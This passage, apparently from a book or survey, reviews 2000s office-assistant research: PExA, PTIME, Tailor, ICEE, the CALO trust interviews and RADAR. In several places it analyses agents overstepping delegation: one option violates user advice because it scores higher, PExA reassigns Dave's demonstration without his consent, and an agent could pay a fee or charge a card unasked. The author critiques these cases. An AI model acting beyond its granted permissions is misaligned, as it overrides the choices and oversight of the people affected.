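To choose among these options, the agent treats the decision as a constraint optimization problem, which means searching for the best-scoring option under a set of restrictions. At the start of each cycle, its state consists of five sets:

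S = (beliefs, desires, candidate goals, adopted goals, intentions)

Each option leads to a different next state. The restrictions are "soft", so each state satisfies them to some degree between 0 and 1. A state's restriction score, v, is that of the restriction it satisfies worst. A second score, f, measures how desirable the state is, for example by adding up the importance of all the adopted goals. The agent can then pick the state with the highest total:

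F = v + f

The agent treats the user's advice as soft restrictions in this calculation, so it may go against the advice, but doing so lowers an option's score. How well this penalty protects the advice depends on how the agent combines the scores. Suppose one option follows all of the user's advice and keeps two goals of importance 0.5 each. It scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Another option badly violates one piece of advice, so v falls to 0.2, but it adds a third goal of importance 0.9. It scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.1, so the agent chooses it and goes against the advice.

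Thangarajah and colleagues also mention comparing options on v first and using f only to break ties. With that ordering, the agent in this example would follow the advice. The Elves had treated prohibitions in a similar way. An office assistant probably needs both methods, since a user who prefers afternoon meetings would often accept a morning one for a good enough reason, but a user who forbids a purchase usually wants no exceptions.

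In the paper's main example, the user has $850 left. The agent is 90 percent of the way through buying a laptop and 25 percent of the way through arranging a trip to a conference on constraint programming. The user then makes a high-priority request to attend another conference, in Europe, but there isn't enough money for all three. The agent could refuse the new trip, drop the laptop or the first conference, cut the first trip down to the main conference without its workshops, or apply for a travel grant, but the user has told it never to drop an intention.

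The agent decides to apply for the grant and shorten the first trip, despite a cancellation penalty for changing it, because in this example it considers only the user's priorities and advice, not the cost of changing plans. This follows the user's instruction exactly, since the agent has dropped nothing. But the user might be annoyed to lose the workshops and pay a penalty before hearing about the grant.

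Thangarajah and colleagues list many other factors that a more careful agent would consider, including the resources needed to undo a plan, the number of other goals and people that depend on it, its chance of success, and the effort already spent. Counting past effort is questionable, since the agent can't recover it whatever it does next. The work remaining, which the model also includes, is a better guide. Users can also give general advice about conflicts, such as telling the agent to avoid dropping anything more than 70 percent complete. That rule would protect the laptop but not the conference trip.

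If no option is clearly best, the agent can ask the user, for instance whether to give up the laptop in order to attend both conferences. Asking makes sense here because the choice depends on the user's priorities, which the agent lacks. But the model was only a proposal on paper. Thangarajah and colleagues did not work out how to solve the optimization problem efficiently, and wrote that experiments would have to show whether the approach was practical for an agent that must react quickly. Part of the idea was working in PExA, which checked requests against the user's commitments and suggested remedies.

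### Advice about methods and advice about permission

PExA turned its users' advice into restrictions on its own choices. It accepted two kinds of advice, which SRI researchers had developed earlier for people supervising teams of software agents.

Advice about methods specifies how the agent should do its tasks. It can favor or rule out a procedure, as in "Avoid rescheduling meetings with Bill." It can also limit how the agent fills in a procedure's details. For example, an instruction to get approval for purchases from Ray or Tom restricts who can approve them without changing the purchasing procedure.

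Users give advice about the scope of autonomy to specify when the agent should involve them. They can require it to ask permission under some condition, as in "Obtain permission before scheduling any meetings after 5:00." They can also reserve a type of decision for themselves, whether about a particular detail, such as which flight to book, or a whole approach, such as how to respond when someone asks to cancel a staff meeting.

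When a user gives a lot of advice, instructions about methods can contradict each other. For example, one may favor email for all invitations and another the telephone for invitations to clients, so the agent needs some way to decide between them. Instructions about permission can't conflict in this way, because each one only adds occasions on which the agent must ask, but too many of them can make the assistant ask so often that it saves no work.

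PExA's advice gives users more precise control than the confidence threshold in DARPA's 2005 plan. An agent can be confident that a 6:00 meeting fits everyone's calendar and still need permission to book it, because the user wants to be home by then. The agent can follow a permission rule without recognizing its own uncertainty, but it must recognize the situation the user had in mind. The rule about 5:00 doesn't cover a meeting that starts at 4:30 and runs until 6:00, so an agent that follows the exact wording will book it without asking.

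### PTIME: a calendar that had to earn its autonomy

PExA's designers knew that many people are reluctant to let anyone else control their schedules, so they expected users to give PTIME, the Personalized Time Manager, autonomy gradually. As PTIME learned a user's preferences, the user would become more confident in it and let it make more decisions alone, such as whether to accept a meeting, when to hold it, how much to tell other people while negotiating a time, and when to send reminders.

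PTIME grew out of an earlier SRI calendar agent. In *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues argued that an agent that shares decisions with its user must keep adapting to the user's changing needs to stay useful. PTIME adapted mostly by observing which schedules the user chose. The user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME turned it into soft restrictions on the time, place and participants, relaxing some if it couldn't satisfy them all. It then offered several possible schedules, usually about ten according to *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018). It offered whole schedules because it would consider moving existing meetings to fit in a new one. When the user picked a schedule, PTIME treated the choice as evidence that the user preferred it to the others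 and updated its model.

At first this model covered only days and times. The team later extended it to other factors, such as who would attend, how broken up the day would be, how many existing plans would have to move, and what the other participants preferred.

PTIME learned from the user's choices among the schedules it offered. It could learn faster by offering schedules that revealed more about the user, but the user might well dislike some of them, which would make it less useful. It compromised by offering varied schedules that it expected the user to like.

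In informal studies, users had little patience for bad suggestions. These were most likely in the first days, when PTIME had little to learn from and users would be forming their opinion of it. The team added a setup stage in which users stated their general preferences and how they would trade one off against another. PTIME combined these statements with what it learned later.

This probably made the early suggestions better, but better suggestions are only weak evidence that PTIME should act alone. When PTIME shows ten schedules, only one has to suit the user, but when it books the meeting itself, its first choice has to be right. Suppose the best schedule is on the list 95 percent of the time but at the top only 60 percent of the time. A user who has always found a good option might reasonably trust PTIME to make suggestions, but would be unpleasantly surprised if it booked meetings alone,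 because it would miss the best schedule 40 percent of the time. To decide whether to grant it autonomy, the user would have to check how often they picked the first option.

A good record at choosing meeting times also doesn't show that PTIME can be trusted with other decisions. Helen might be unavailable on Thursday because of a job interview. Even if PTIME had always scheduled her meetings at convenient times, that wouldn't show how much it would tell a colleague who asked why she was busy. The Elves had already accidentally revealed people's private ratings of meetings. PTIME would have needed a separate record for each kind of decision before a user could safely trust it with more of them.

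### Tailor: changing a procedure in plain sentences

PExA's procedures were too complex for the automatic learning methods of the time to produce alone, so the designers let users teach it. One tool, Tailor, changed the procedures to match short instructions in ordinary English, such as "Prepay with my credit card when the fee is less than $500."

Tailor first looks through PExA's current activities for the action that this instruction affects. It then searches for what "the fee" refers to and fills in anything the user has left out. The instruction may have several readings, because a conference can charge one fee for the main event and another for a workshop. Tailor simulates the possible changes to see how each would affect the rest of the procedure, then shows the user the most promising versions and asks which is right. PExA can load the change while it is running, so the new behavior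 can start at once.

In tests, users added steps, reordered them and changed conditions without knowing how PExA represented its procedures. This kind of teaching also has an advantage over learning from behavior, because the user knows about the change and has confirmed it. The Elves' users had been uneasy when learning changed their agents' behavior without warning.

But confirming a change doesn't show a user all its effects. The credit card instruction looks like a preference about how to pay, but it also affects permission, because in Helen's scenario PExA asked before charging her card. If PExA treats the new instruction as standing consent, it may charge $499 without asking, and may do so several times in a week. Tailor's simulation could show how a change affected other steps in the plan, but it's less clear that it would show how many approval requests the user would no longer get.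 A useful confirmation message would have included that number and the number of recent payments the new rule would have covered.

### Reassigning work when its owner doesn't answer

Each PExA agent belonged to one person, but the agents exchanged requests and could move tasks between people using Machinetta, a descendant of the software that had coordinated the Elves.

In the same scenario, Helen's project is preparing for a visit from its sponsor. Sixty hours before the visit, PExA detects that Dave is behind on his two demonstrations and that his calendar is nearly full for the next two days. It assigns one demonstration to Alice.

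PExA used a partially observable Markov decision process to decide when to do this. The Elves' planning method had treated Friday's current situation as fully known. PExA's agent can't observe Dave's progress, so it keeps a probability for each possible state of his work and updates these as evidence comes in. Its policy then determines whether it waits, asks Dave if he will finish on time, or moves the task. It moves the task if Dave replies that he can't finish or doesn't reply soon enough.

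The designers knew that hasty reassignment was a risk. They also thought the agent might have more recent and detailed information than Dave about deadlines and which tasks depended on others. Calculating these policies took a lot of computing time, but the team reported that ignoring combinations of probabilities that could never arise in practice could speed it up by orders of magnitude.

The arrangement resembles the Elves' transfer-of-control strategies, except that the agent reassigns a task instead of postponing or cancelling a meeting. A reassignment is harder to undo than a 15-minute delay. If Dave has been working on the demonstration all day with his email closed, the agent may take his silence as a sign of trouble and give the task to Alice. Two people will then be preparing the same demonstration, or Dave will find out that his work was unnecessary. Alice will also have a job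 she didn't ask for, and Dave may feel that the software has criticized him in front of a colleague.

Delegation was meant to prevent this kind of surprise by letting users choose what to hand over. In this case, though, software acting for the project changes the work of two people who had not delegated the decision. A permission rule that Helen gives her own assistant would protect Dave only if she had thought of him when writing it. A simple protection would have been to leave the task with Dave until Alice accepted it.

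### Help that nobody requested

Reassigning Dave's task is an example of proactive behavior, meaning help that the agent starts without being asked. By 2007, PExA also proactively sent reminders, reported important events and objected to requests that looked like mistakes. Its designers justified this by arguing that software could sometimes keep track of a busy person's commitments better than the person could. But they had programmed each behavior individually, and they wanted a more general method that would let an assistant work out for itself when to help.

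In *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent*, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2007) proposed adding a separate layer above the part of the agent that carries out tasks. This layer identifies actions that might help the user, then determines when performing them is appropriate. Separating these steps matters because a helpful action can come at a bad time, or the user may want to make the decision.

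In 2009 the same researchers and two colleagues compared the assistant they wanted to a courteous butler. The journal version of this work is Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2012), in *The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management*. According to its list of desired properties, proactive behavior should be:

- **Valuable:** it advances the user's interests and tasks, in the user's own opinion.
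- **Pertinent:** it fits the current situation.
- **Competent:** it stays within what the agent knows and is able to do.
- **Unobtrusive:** it doesn't interrupt the user or interfere with their work without good reason.
- **Transparent:** the user can understand it.
- **Controllable:** the user can inspect it and decide how far it may go.
- **Deferent:** it doesn't impose itself on the user.
- **Anticipatory:** it takes account of future needs and opportunities as well as present ones.
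- **Safe:** it keeps bad consequences to a minimum, again in the user's opinion.

Some of these properties conflict. An agent that anticipates problems early will often raise them before they seem pertinent. The most valuable help may also be the least safe. If Helen's registration deadline is an hour away and she is on a plane, paying the fee would help her much more than sending a reminder she won't see, but it would spend her money without her permission.

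The separate layer limits risky actions by requiring a second judgment after the agent has identified something helpful to do. The agent could remind Helen about the registration fee, offer to pay it, prepare the payment for her approval, or pay it. Each option does more for her than the one before, but would also do more harm if she has changed her mind about the trip. An agent designed for safety and control will generally choose one of the earlier options unless it has clear permission to go further. The list of properties covers more of what people dislike about pushy software than Horvitz's rule did, but it gives no formula for weighing value against safety.

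To follow the list, the agent also has to know a lot about its user. It has to predict what is valuable and safe "in the user's opinion" before it acts, and it has to know what the user is doing to avoid being obtrusive. In 2007 PExA didn't use any method for recognizing the user's current activity, although other CALO researchers were working on this. It could detect that a deadline was close, but not whether the user was in the middle of a difficult conversation. It also hadn't learned how individual users liked to interact with it.

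### What users had to know in advance

PExA's approach depends on users knowing what they can safely delegate. The designers had good reason to let users choose, since people know their own work better than the software does. But users choose badly in some of the designers' own examples, such as the forgotten laptop order. In another, Helen asks to attend a conference she can't afford, and PExA catches the problem because her budget is in its records.

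She then tells PExA to continue because she is sure that the grant will come through. If the department turns her down, she will have spent money she doesn't have on a trip she can't make. PExA has no obvious way to test her confidence, although it could have asked whether the fee was refundable or waited for the grant until the deadline was close. The feasibility check is useful against errors that contradict recorded facts, but it gives much less protection against a user's excessive optimism.

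To judge whether a task is safe to delegate, users also have to know which steps PExA will take and where it will stop to ask, and they can learn little of this from a task's name on a menu. They could find out by starting with small tasks and watching closely, or by asking the explanation component how PExA would carry out a task. But the designers built PExA for people with too much to do, who are the least likely to do either.

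Advice also depends on users being able to state their limits before anything goes wrong. The Elves' users had written few rules. The PTIME team had reasons to doubt that people could fully state even their scheduling preferences. They cited research in which forms for entering preferences had led people to give untrue ones, and they had PTIME keep learning from users' choices after setup, partly because users had preferences they hadn't mentioned.

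PTIME could correct an incomplete description of its user's preferences, but PExA had no equivalent for permissions. As of 2007, it learned scheduling preferences from users' behavior, not when users wanted it to ask before acting. If a user forgot to say that the agent must never move a meeting with a client, the agent might move one before it learned of the limit. Letting the software loosen such limits by itself would be risky, but it could have learned to tighten them. For example, after a user reversed two changes to client meetings, PExA could have proposed a permission rule for all client meetings.

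People may also find it easier to recognize a limit when an assistant asks "Should I move your meeting with the client?" than to list in advance what it should never do. An assistant that asked often at first and offered to turn the answers into standing advice would have needed less foresight from its users. But it would also have interrupted them most in the early weeks, when PTIME's users had the least patience.

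### What the tests measured

PExA's early tests could not settle these doubts. Fifteen people used prototypes for a week, and their comments helped the designers refine the system. The team also ran informal studies of individual parts, but as of 2007 it had not evaluated the system comprehensively. A small group of users within the research team had only recently received PTIME, and they did not yet have the component that carried out tasks. The designers said evaluations of such software were rare, partly because a test has to measure how well a person and the software perform together, which takes expensive user studies, and partly because people often disagree about what counts as a good result.

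The calendar work went furthest toward daily use. By 2008 several of PTIME's developers had built Emma, a calendar assistant that worked with commercial calendar software, and SRI was using it internally (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2008, *Emma*). In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) studied how the intended users scheduled their time, what help they wanted and how they liked to receive reminders. The team used the findings to redesign the calendar tool, and Weber and Yorke-Smith stressed that usability mattered for adoption and continued use. The PTIME team also evaluated how useful people found the system.

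Most of the formal testing was about learning. CALO's experiments simulated a period of real use in a controlled setting to measure how much learning improved PTIME's performance, and DARPA's annual tests had the same emphasis. Yorke-Smith later wrote that the evaluation had focused almost entirely on the technology and too little on whether it was useful and usable. At the start, the team hadn't realized how robust the software would need to be before anyone could evaluate it properly.

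*Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), the longer study of six years of this work, describes the resulting difficulty. The researchers needed data from people using a finished system, but they had to run their evaluations before they had one. Yorke-Smith learned, among other things, that results for a whole system can mislead about one component, and vice versa, and that some user behavior appears only in real use.

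A simulated week can show that PTIME's suggestions improved, but it probably can't show whether users would trust it, because the participants have no client to offend and no private appointment to reveal. To find out whether users granted more autonomy as their confidence grew, the researchers would have had to follow them for months and record which permissions they gave, which they revoked, and what had gone wrong just before they revoked them.

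## CALO's explanation system and what its users said about trust

The Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE) was the part of CALO that explained its behavior. Someone who had delegated a purchase to PExA, CALO's task assistant, might hear nothing for days, and could ask ICEE what was happening. Researchers at Stanford University and SRI built ICEE, and some of these researchers also interviewed users about what made them trust CALO. In *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, McGuinness, Glass and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to rely on an assistant until it can justify its decisions. They say it should be able to show that it is following a suitable procedure and using accurate, current information. If it learns, it may also have to explain how and why its procedures have changed.

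### What the task engine had to record

CALO carried out tasks with SPARK, an SRI program based on the belief-desire-intention design. A program of this kind can do its job without keeping everything a user might ask about. It has to know that it is waiting for a signature, for example, but not who taught it to wait. ICEE's builders therefore specified three kinds of information that a task engine must make available:

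- **Procedure information** covers the steps of a procedure and where it came from, including whether a person wrote it or the software learned it.
- **Execution information** covers what the engine is doing now and what it has finished.
- **Projection information** covers what the engine expects to do next, and the alternatives it had at earlier decisions.

A component called a wrapper took a snapshot of SPARK's state. It started with the engine's current intentions, looked up the procedure that had led to each one, and then the conditions that had held when that procedure began. It repeated these queries until it had the whole chain, which it stored in a database whose format didn't depend on SPARK. Developers could adapt ICEE to explain a different task engine by replacing only the wrapper. The team was already designing a version for another DARPA learning program.

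ICEE then turned the snapshot into a formal justification, which is a kind of proof. Its conclusion is that the engine is currently carrying out some task T, and it has three supports:

relevant(T) and applicable(T) and unfinished(T) → executing(T)

The task is relevant if it serves a larger goal that the user already knows and accepts. It is applicable if the conditions for starting it were met when it started, which can include the reasons for choosing it over another task. It is unfinished if at least one condition for ending it has not been met.

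Most earlier explanation systems could show which rules had led a program to its answer, but they generally could not explain a task that was still in progress. Such a task can go on for weeks, and its user may well want to know why.

ICEE wrote its justifications in Proof Markup Language, a format that stores the source and author of information along with each step of reasoning. Other parts of CALO already used the format to explain their answers, so an explanation of a task could draw on the same records. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) describes how language models without logs can give answers about a robot that don't match reality. ICEE avoided this problem because it worked from a record of what the engine had done.

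### A purchase that waits for two approvals

In one of the team's examples, CALO buys a laptop in three steps. It gets three quotes, has someone sign an approval form, and sends the order to the purchasing department. The condition for ending each step is typically also a condition for starting the next, so a missing signature delays the order.

A sample dialogue shows what happens when a user asks about such a delay. The user has told the assistant to purchase some equipment, and the work has stopped at a step called "Wait for approval". The user asks why the assistant is doing this. ICEE's justification would contain something like this:

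| Part of the justification | What the record contains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Waiting is a step in a purchase the user requested | Why are you doing this? |
| Applicability | The price is over $2,500, and the user once taught the assistant to get two approvals above that price | Why do you need two approvals? |
| Termination | The assistant doesn't yet have both approvals | Why haven't you finished? |

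ICEE had several strategies for answering. The simplest was to show how the step fits into the larger task, in this case that the assistant is waiting for approval as part of purchasing equipment. The user could probably have guessed this. In the dialogue, ICEE instead explains where the procedure came from. It reminds the user that they asked for the purchase and taught the assistant to get two approvals whenever the price is above $2,500. The user learns that the delay comes from their own instruction, which they can change.

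ICEE chose a strategy based on the state of the system, its earlier exchanges with the user, and a model of the user that in 2007 contained only preferences. It then suggested follow-up questions. In the dialogue, the user can ask why the step isn't finished, when the whole purchase will be complete, or when the assistant learned to make purchases this way. The answers draw on different parts of the record, so a user can get more detail without reading the whole proof.

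*A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) sorted the possible questions into types and proposed alternative ways of answering each. ICEE could handle questions about the reason for a task, its status, its history, and the order and timing of its future steps. Users could also ask who had requested a task and where its procedure came from, but they couldn't ask about anything outside the record. ICEE could trace the two approvals back to the user's instruction, but if the user had been following a company policy that had since changed, the record would not show it.

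Explanations and corrections work well together in this example. A user who no longer wants the rule can change it with a sentence to Tailor, PExA's tool for editing procedures. Tailor's developers described a similar case, in which CALO always asked for authorization to buy a laptop, although the organization might require it only above a certain price. An explanation there would show the user which step to correct.

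An explanation could also reveal that Tailor had turned an instruction into the wrong rule, provided that ICEE displayed the stored rule. If ICEE repeated the user's original sentence instead, the mistake would be harder to find, because that sentence was correct.

The purchase is fairly easy to explain, since nothing has gone wrong and the user taught the rule explicitly. A scheduling preference that PTIME, CALO's calendar tool, had inferred from dozens of choices would be harder to explain, because it would not come from a single instruction. In 2007 ICEE had only a limited number of explanation strategies, and its builders were still working on how to explain conflicts and failures, for which users probably need explanations most.

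### What 14 users said

For *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed 14 SRI employees. Ten had used CALO for about two weeks and four for about a day. The interviewers used a script of 40 questions to find out what influenced users' trust and what users would like to ask an assistant in order to understand its answers.

They grouped the results into eight themes:

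- **Usability:** whether a complex prototype was workable enough to use at all.
- **Being ignored:** the feeling that CALO took no notice of what users told it.
- **Context-sensitive questions:** the wish to ask questions that fit the situation.
- **Granularity:** getting the right amount of detail.
- **Transparency:** being able to see how CALO had reached a result.
- **Provenance:** knowing where its information came from.
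- **Expectations:** having a realistic idea of what CALO could do.
- **Autonomy and verification:** deciding what CALO could do alone, and being able to check it.

Ten of the 14 participants named transparency first. Users wanted to be able to ask why CALO had acted as it did and which sources it had used. ICEE's builders used the interviews to decide which explanations to support first.

The participants said they trusted CALO between 25 and 60 percent of the time, and then only if they could check its work and override it. These percentages are hard to interpret, because someone who trusted CALO's meeting suggestions completely and its email sorting not at all might give the same figure as someone who half trusted both. The condition matters more than the percentages, because users who insist on checking everything haven't really delegated the work.

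#### Why one wrong answer mattered so much

A single wrong answer could greatly reduce users' trust in CALO, probably in part because right answers did so little to build it. According to early results from McGuinness and colleagues, most of the ten people who used CALO for two weeks were wary of it because they couldn't see how it worked. This was true whatever their technical background, and they ranged from an active developer of CALO to someone who had never heard of the project. Even when a result looked reasonable, users tried to verify it, in case it was a fluke or relied on the wrong information.

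A small calculation with invented numbers shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a user thinks CALO is equally likely to be a good assistant that is right 95 percent of the time or a poor one that is right 60 percent of the time. After one wrong answer, the probability that it is the good one falls from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 11 percent

CALO would then have to give five right answers in a row to get back above 50 percent. The user would also have to notice that all five were right, which takes more effort than noticing a mistake such as a double-booked meeting.

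An explanation that shows what caused a mistake can limit the loss of trust. If CALO booked the wrong room because someone had entered the wrong number in the directory, the user has no reason to doubt its email sorting. If CALO confused two people with the same first name, the user should probably trust it less with anything involving names. Without an explanation, the user can't tell which happened, so it makes sense to doubt everything. Learning adds to the problem, because the software may have changed since it performed well last month.

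#### Why sources helped

Many of the ten people who used CALO for two weeks said they didn't know whether to trust a result because they didn't know what information CALO had used. They said that if CALO showed them its sources, they would need to do little or no further checking.

This is plausible because people can judge a source without understanding the software. Few office workers can assess a learning algorithm, but most know that the staff directory is more reliable than a signature in a three-year-old email. Knowing the source also makes checking quicker. A link to the original message lets a user confirm a deadline in seconds, while a user who has to search for the message may as well have found the deadline without help.

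Trusting a result only because of its source carries some risk. CALO could pick the right email and still extract the wrong date from it. A user who sees that the date came from the director's message may be less inclined to open the message, so naming a good source could make this kind of error harder to catch.

#### Why users drew the line at actions with outside effects

Users were much more reluctant to let CALO take actions in the world than to let it find or organize information. This fits their insistence on checking and overriding its decisions, which requires some time between a decision and its effects. Once CALO has sent an email to the wrong person, the user can get an explanation but can no longer stop the email.

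An explanation is more useful before the assistant acts. ICEE could describe how the assistant would carry out a task, so a user could review the steps before delegating it. But this can prevent a mistake only if the assistant waits until the user has read the explanation and agreed. The user is then protected mainly by the right to approve the action, which the explanation helps them use well.

### How much explanation could fix

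Glass and colleagues concluded that explanations could address the majority of the concerns their users had raised. The claim depends on how well explanation suits each of the eight themes, and the match is uneven:

| Theme | What an explanation could do | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Usability | Clarify a confusing result | Fix slow, unreliable or awkward software |
| Being ignored | Show what became of the user's instruction | Make the software follow it |
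| Context-sensitive questions | Answer them directly | Cover questions outside the record |
| Granularity | Give a short answer, then more on request | Predict how much each user wants |
| Transparency | Show the reasoning | Improve bad reasoning |
| Provenance | Name the sources | Check that the software read them correctly |
| Expectations | Describe what the assistant can do | Make it do more |
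| Autonomy and verification | Make checking quicker | Provide approval, override and undo |

Explanation looks like the main remedy for four of the themes and a partial one for most of the others, so "majority" is defensible as a count. But two of those four, the right questions and the right amount of detail, describe what makes an explanation good rather than separate reasons to distrust an assistant. Asking people what they want explained also leads them to talk a lot about explanations.

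Glass and colleagues argued that their remedies matched users' concerns, but they didn't measure this or compare people who used CALO with explanations to people who used it without. When the two-week users said that seeing sources would let them trust results, they were predicting their own behavior. McGuinness and colleagues write that evaluation "has demonstrated" that understanding is a key factor in trust, but this overstates the evidence, because the interviews show only that users believed it was.

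The participants all worked for the institute that led CALO, and several had helped to build it. The two-week users knew in advance that the interviews would be about trust and understanding, which may have made them pay more attention to both. The participants' ties to CALO could have biased the results either way, since people who built the system might have been more forgiving than ordinary office workers, or more aware of its faults. Still, if people at CALO's own institute trusted it no more than 60 percent of the time, outsiders probably wouldn't have given it much more freedom.

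The team planned further evaluation, but published results are hard to find. Glass's 2011 Stanford dissertation about ICEE, *Explanation of adaptive systems*, turned mainly to how explanations could improve machine learning. It doesn't establish whether ICEE made users trust CALO more, or whether more trust would have been justified.

### Letting users correct the learner

Explanations could easily make the complaint about being ignored worse, because a user who sees exactly why the software made a mistake will expect to be able to correct it. A group at Oregon State University studied this problem in email-sorting experiments that CALO helped to fund. The acknowledgments in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, by Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, list the same DARPA contract number as CALO's own publications, alongside funding from Intel and the National Science Foundation.

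The experiment, published in 2007, used 122 messages that an employee of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, had sorted into four folders. Two standard learning programs predicted the folder for each message. One learned explicit rules and was right 75 percent of the time. The other, naive Bayes, gave each word a weight for or against each folder and was right 60 percent of the time.

Thirteen students without computer science backgrounds reviewed the predictions on paper, with pens to mark whatever they liked. They saw three styles of explanation, for 15 minutes each:

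- **Rules** showed the rule that had decided the case, such as putting any message from a particular sender in the Resume folder.
- **Keywords** listed up to five words that had counted for the chosen folder and up to five that had counted against it.
- **Similarity** showed an earlier message from the folder that resembled the new one, and highlighted words they shared.

Nine of the 13 participants found explanations based on rules the easiest to understand. Those based on keywords worked fairly well, but the list of words that counted against a folder confused people. Explanations based on similarity did badly. Only four participants could predict where a program that worked this way would put a new message, and only three could come close to explaining a decision it had made.

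Yet three people liked the similarity style best. Some of them enjoyed its chatty wording, which began with "Wow!", though the researchers had not meant to test the wording. Judging explanations by how people feel about them can therefore mislead, because users may like an explanation, and perhaps trust the software more because of it, without understanding what the software is doing.

Participants made 331 criticisms and suggestions, more than half of them about words the program should have considered or ignored. Others were more ambitious, such as filing a reply with the message it answered, or treating typing errors as a sign that a message was personal. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing learning methods could incorporate roughly half of the suggestions, although many of these would require much background knowledge.

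The participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program on 28 percent of the messages, correctly on 22 percent and wrongly on 6 percent, judging by where the original owner had filed them. About one in five of their corrections therefore replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They may have made some of these errors because they lacked knowledge that only the owner had.

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) then tested whether the advice would help in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*. They turned the participants' comments about words into restrictions on a naive Bayes program. The program dropped any word a participant had dismissed. When a participant had called a word important, the program had to give it a positive weight for the chosen folder and treat it as a better clue than the strongest words the participant hadn't mentioned.

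They compared this with a program that learned only the correct folder for each message and not the participants' reasons. On 371 new messages from two of the folders, the program that used the reasons was less accurate on average, by about 5 percent with participants' advice on keyword explanations and about 3 percent with their advice on similarity explanations. The advice helped for only three participants in the keyword group and four in the similarity group.

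Stumpf and colleagues found several causes. People often suggested the most obvious words, such as "enron" for Enron News, which the program had already learned. Some suggested too few words to change any decisions. In other cases, the restrictions forced the program into worse settings overall.

The advice worked poorly partly because it had to change a statistical program. A user who tells Tailor to require two approvals above $2,500 changes one step of one procedure and can see the change. Telling a statistical program that a word is important affects every message that contains the word and indirectly changes the weights of other words. The program may follow the instruction exactly and still sort more messages wrongly the next week. The user would then have good reason to feel ignored, and an accurate explanation of the new weights probably wouldn't help much.

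These tests used comments that participants had already made, so no participant saw the effects of their own advice. Stumpf and colleagues also tried a second method, co-training, which uses unsorted email. They concluded from all their experiments that this kind of exchange between users and learning programs was feasible. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* later developed the idea into a general approach in which the software explains each prediction and the user explains any corrections back. Interaction also seems to have helped in DARPA's later Explainable AI program, where many teams got better results once people could interact with explanations, according to *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*.

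### How trust changed during a task

CALO's interviewers asked about trust after people had finished using the software. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) measured trust repeatedly during a task. They knew about the CALO interviews but thought researchers still paid too little attention to how trust develops.

Fifteen students and university staff used AutoCoder, a program that helps researchers label passages in an interview transcript. Participants labeled three passages themselves, and the program then labeled the rest for them to accept or correct. One group saw explanations based on the words and punctuation in each passage, while the other saw none. At intervals over 60 to 90 minutes, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted AutoCoder to help with the remaining passages. They also said what they were thinking as they worked.

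Trust in AutoCoder rose at first and then fell back to its starting level among people who saw explanations, and it declined among those who didn't. The comments suggest that the two groups were judging different things. People who saw explanations talked mostly about how well AutoCoder was doing, and they trusted it more while it seemed to be learning and less when it started making mistakes. People without explanations repeatedly said that they couldn't work out how it made its decisions.

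Holliday and colleagues point out that a single questionnaire at the end would have missed most of this, because explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall trust. But with only 15 participants, the study could have detected only a large effect. The detailed accounts come from four people, whom the researchers chose because they were representative of their groups and made the most revealing comments. The two patterns are therefore better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding about users in general.

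If the hypothesis is right, explanations would have dealt with the complaint that ten of the 14 interviewees named first, but users would then have judged CALO more by its accuracy. Because the prototype made frequent mistakes, they could easily have trusted it less. That would have been good for users, who need to know when an assistant is too unreliable to trust, even if it did nothing for adoption.

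The University of Manitoba's *Explanation Interfaces in Intelligent Interactive Systems* reports from its own studies that the usefulness of explanations also depends heavily on the person and the task. A user choosing between two meeting times may not care how PTIME ranked them, but would probably want a full explanation and a chance to say no before CALO spent $2,500.

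## RADAR: nothing others can see without approval

Like CALO's users, the designers of RADAR at Carnegie Mellon were more cautious about actions with outside effects. RADAR's agents could read the user's email, pick out tasks, fill in forms and plan the user's work without asking. But they generally needed the user's approval before doing anything that other people or computer systems could notice.

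The designers were mainly worried about mistakes that other people would see. *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues, 2009) explains that such a mistake could embarrass the user or leak private information, and that either might stop people from trusting or using the assistant. If the user caught a mistake in a draft, the only harm was the time it took to fix, so the rule gave the agents a lot of freedom in how they prepared work.

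All four failures the Electric Elves team listed were visible to colleagues, so this rule would have given the user a chance to stop them. It would also have brought back the Elves' original problem of agents waiting for absent users. RADAR's designers could accept some waiting because their user was at a desk, working through an inbox.

RADAR's rule was stricter than the one in CALO's task assistant, PExA. In its designers' scenario, PExA wrote to the procurement and travel offices without checking with Helen, its user. Under RADAR's rule, she would normally have seen both messages first. She would have had more to approve, but she wouldn't have had to think of the limit herself.

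Visibility to others is only a rough guide to harm, though. If an assistant deletes the only copy of a report, its user suffers a serious loss that nobody else sees. The rule also doesn't cover what an assistant fails to do. When RADAR overlooked a request, it had nothing to show the user for approval.

### From an email to a finished form

Early in the project, the researchers watched office workers who handled email requests by filling in forms. The workers saved up similar requests and did them together, partly to avoid logging in to the same system repeatedly. Ordinary email programs make this awkward, because sorting by sender or date scatters similar requests across the inbox. RADAR therefore turned the inbox into a list of tasks that users could sort by type.

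In one of the designers' examples, Meredith works at a hotel that will host part of a conference. She emails the conference planner, who uses RADAR, to say that the hotel's website has outdated information about a room called the Sternwheeler.

RADAR's email classifier checks her message for signs of eight kinds of task. It checks for each kind separately, so one email can produce several tasks or none, but it can't detect two tasks of the same kind in one message. It can also use stored background facts, such as which building a room is in or that some people are allergic to peanuts. Here it finds a request to change a room's details and adds a task to the list.

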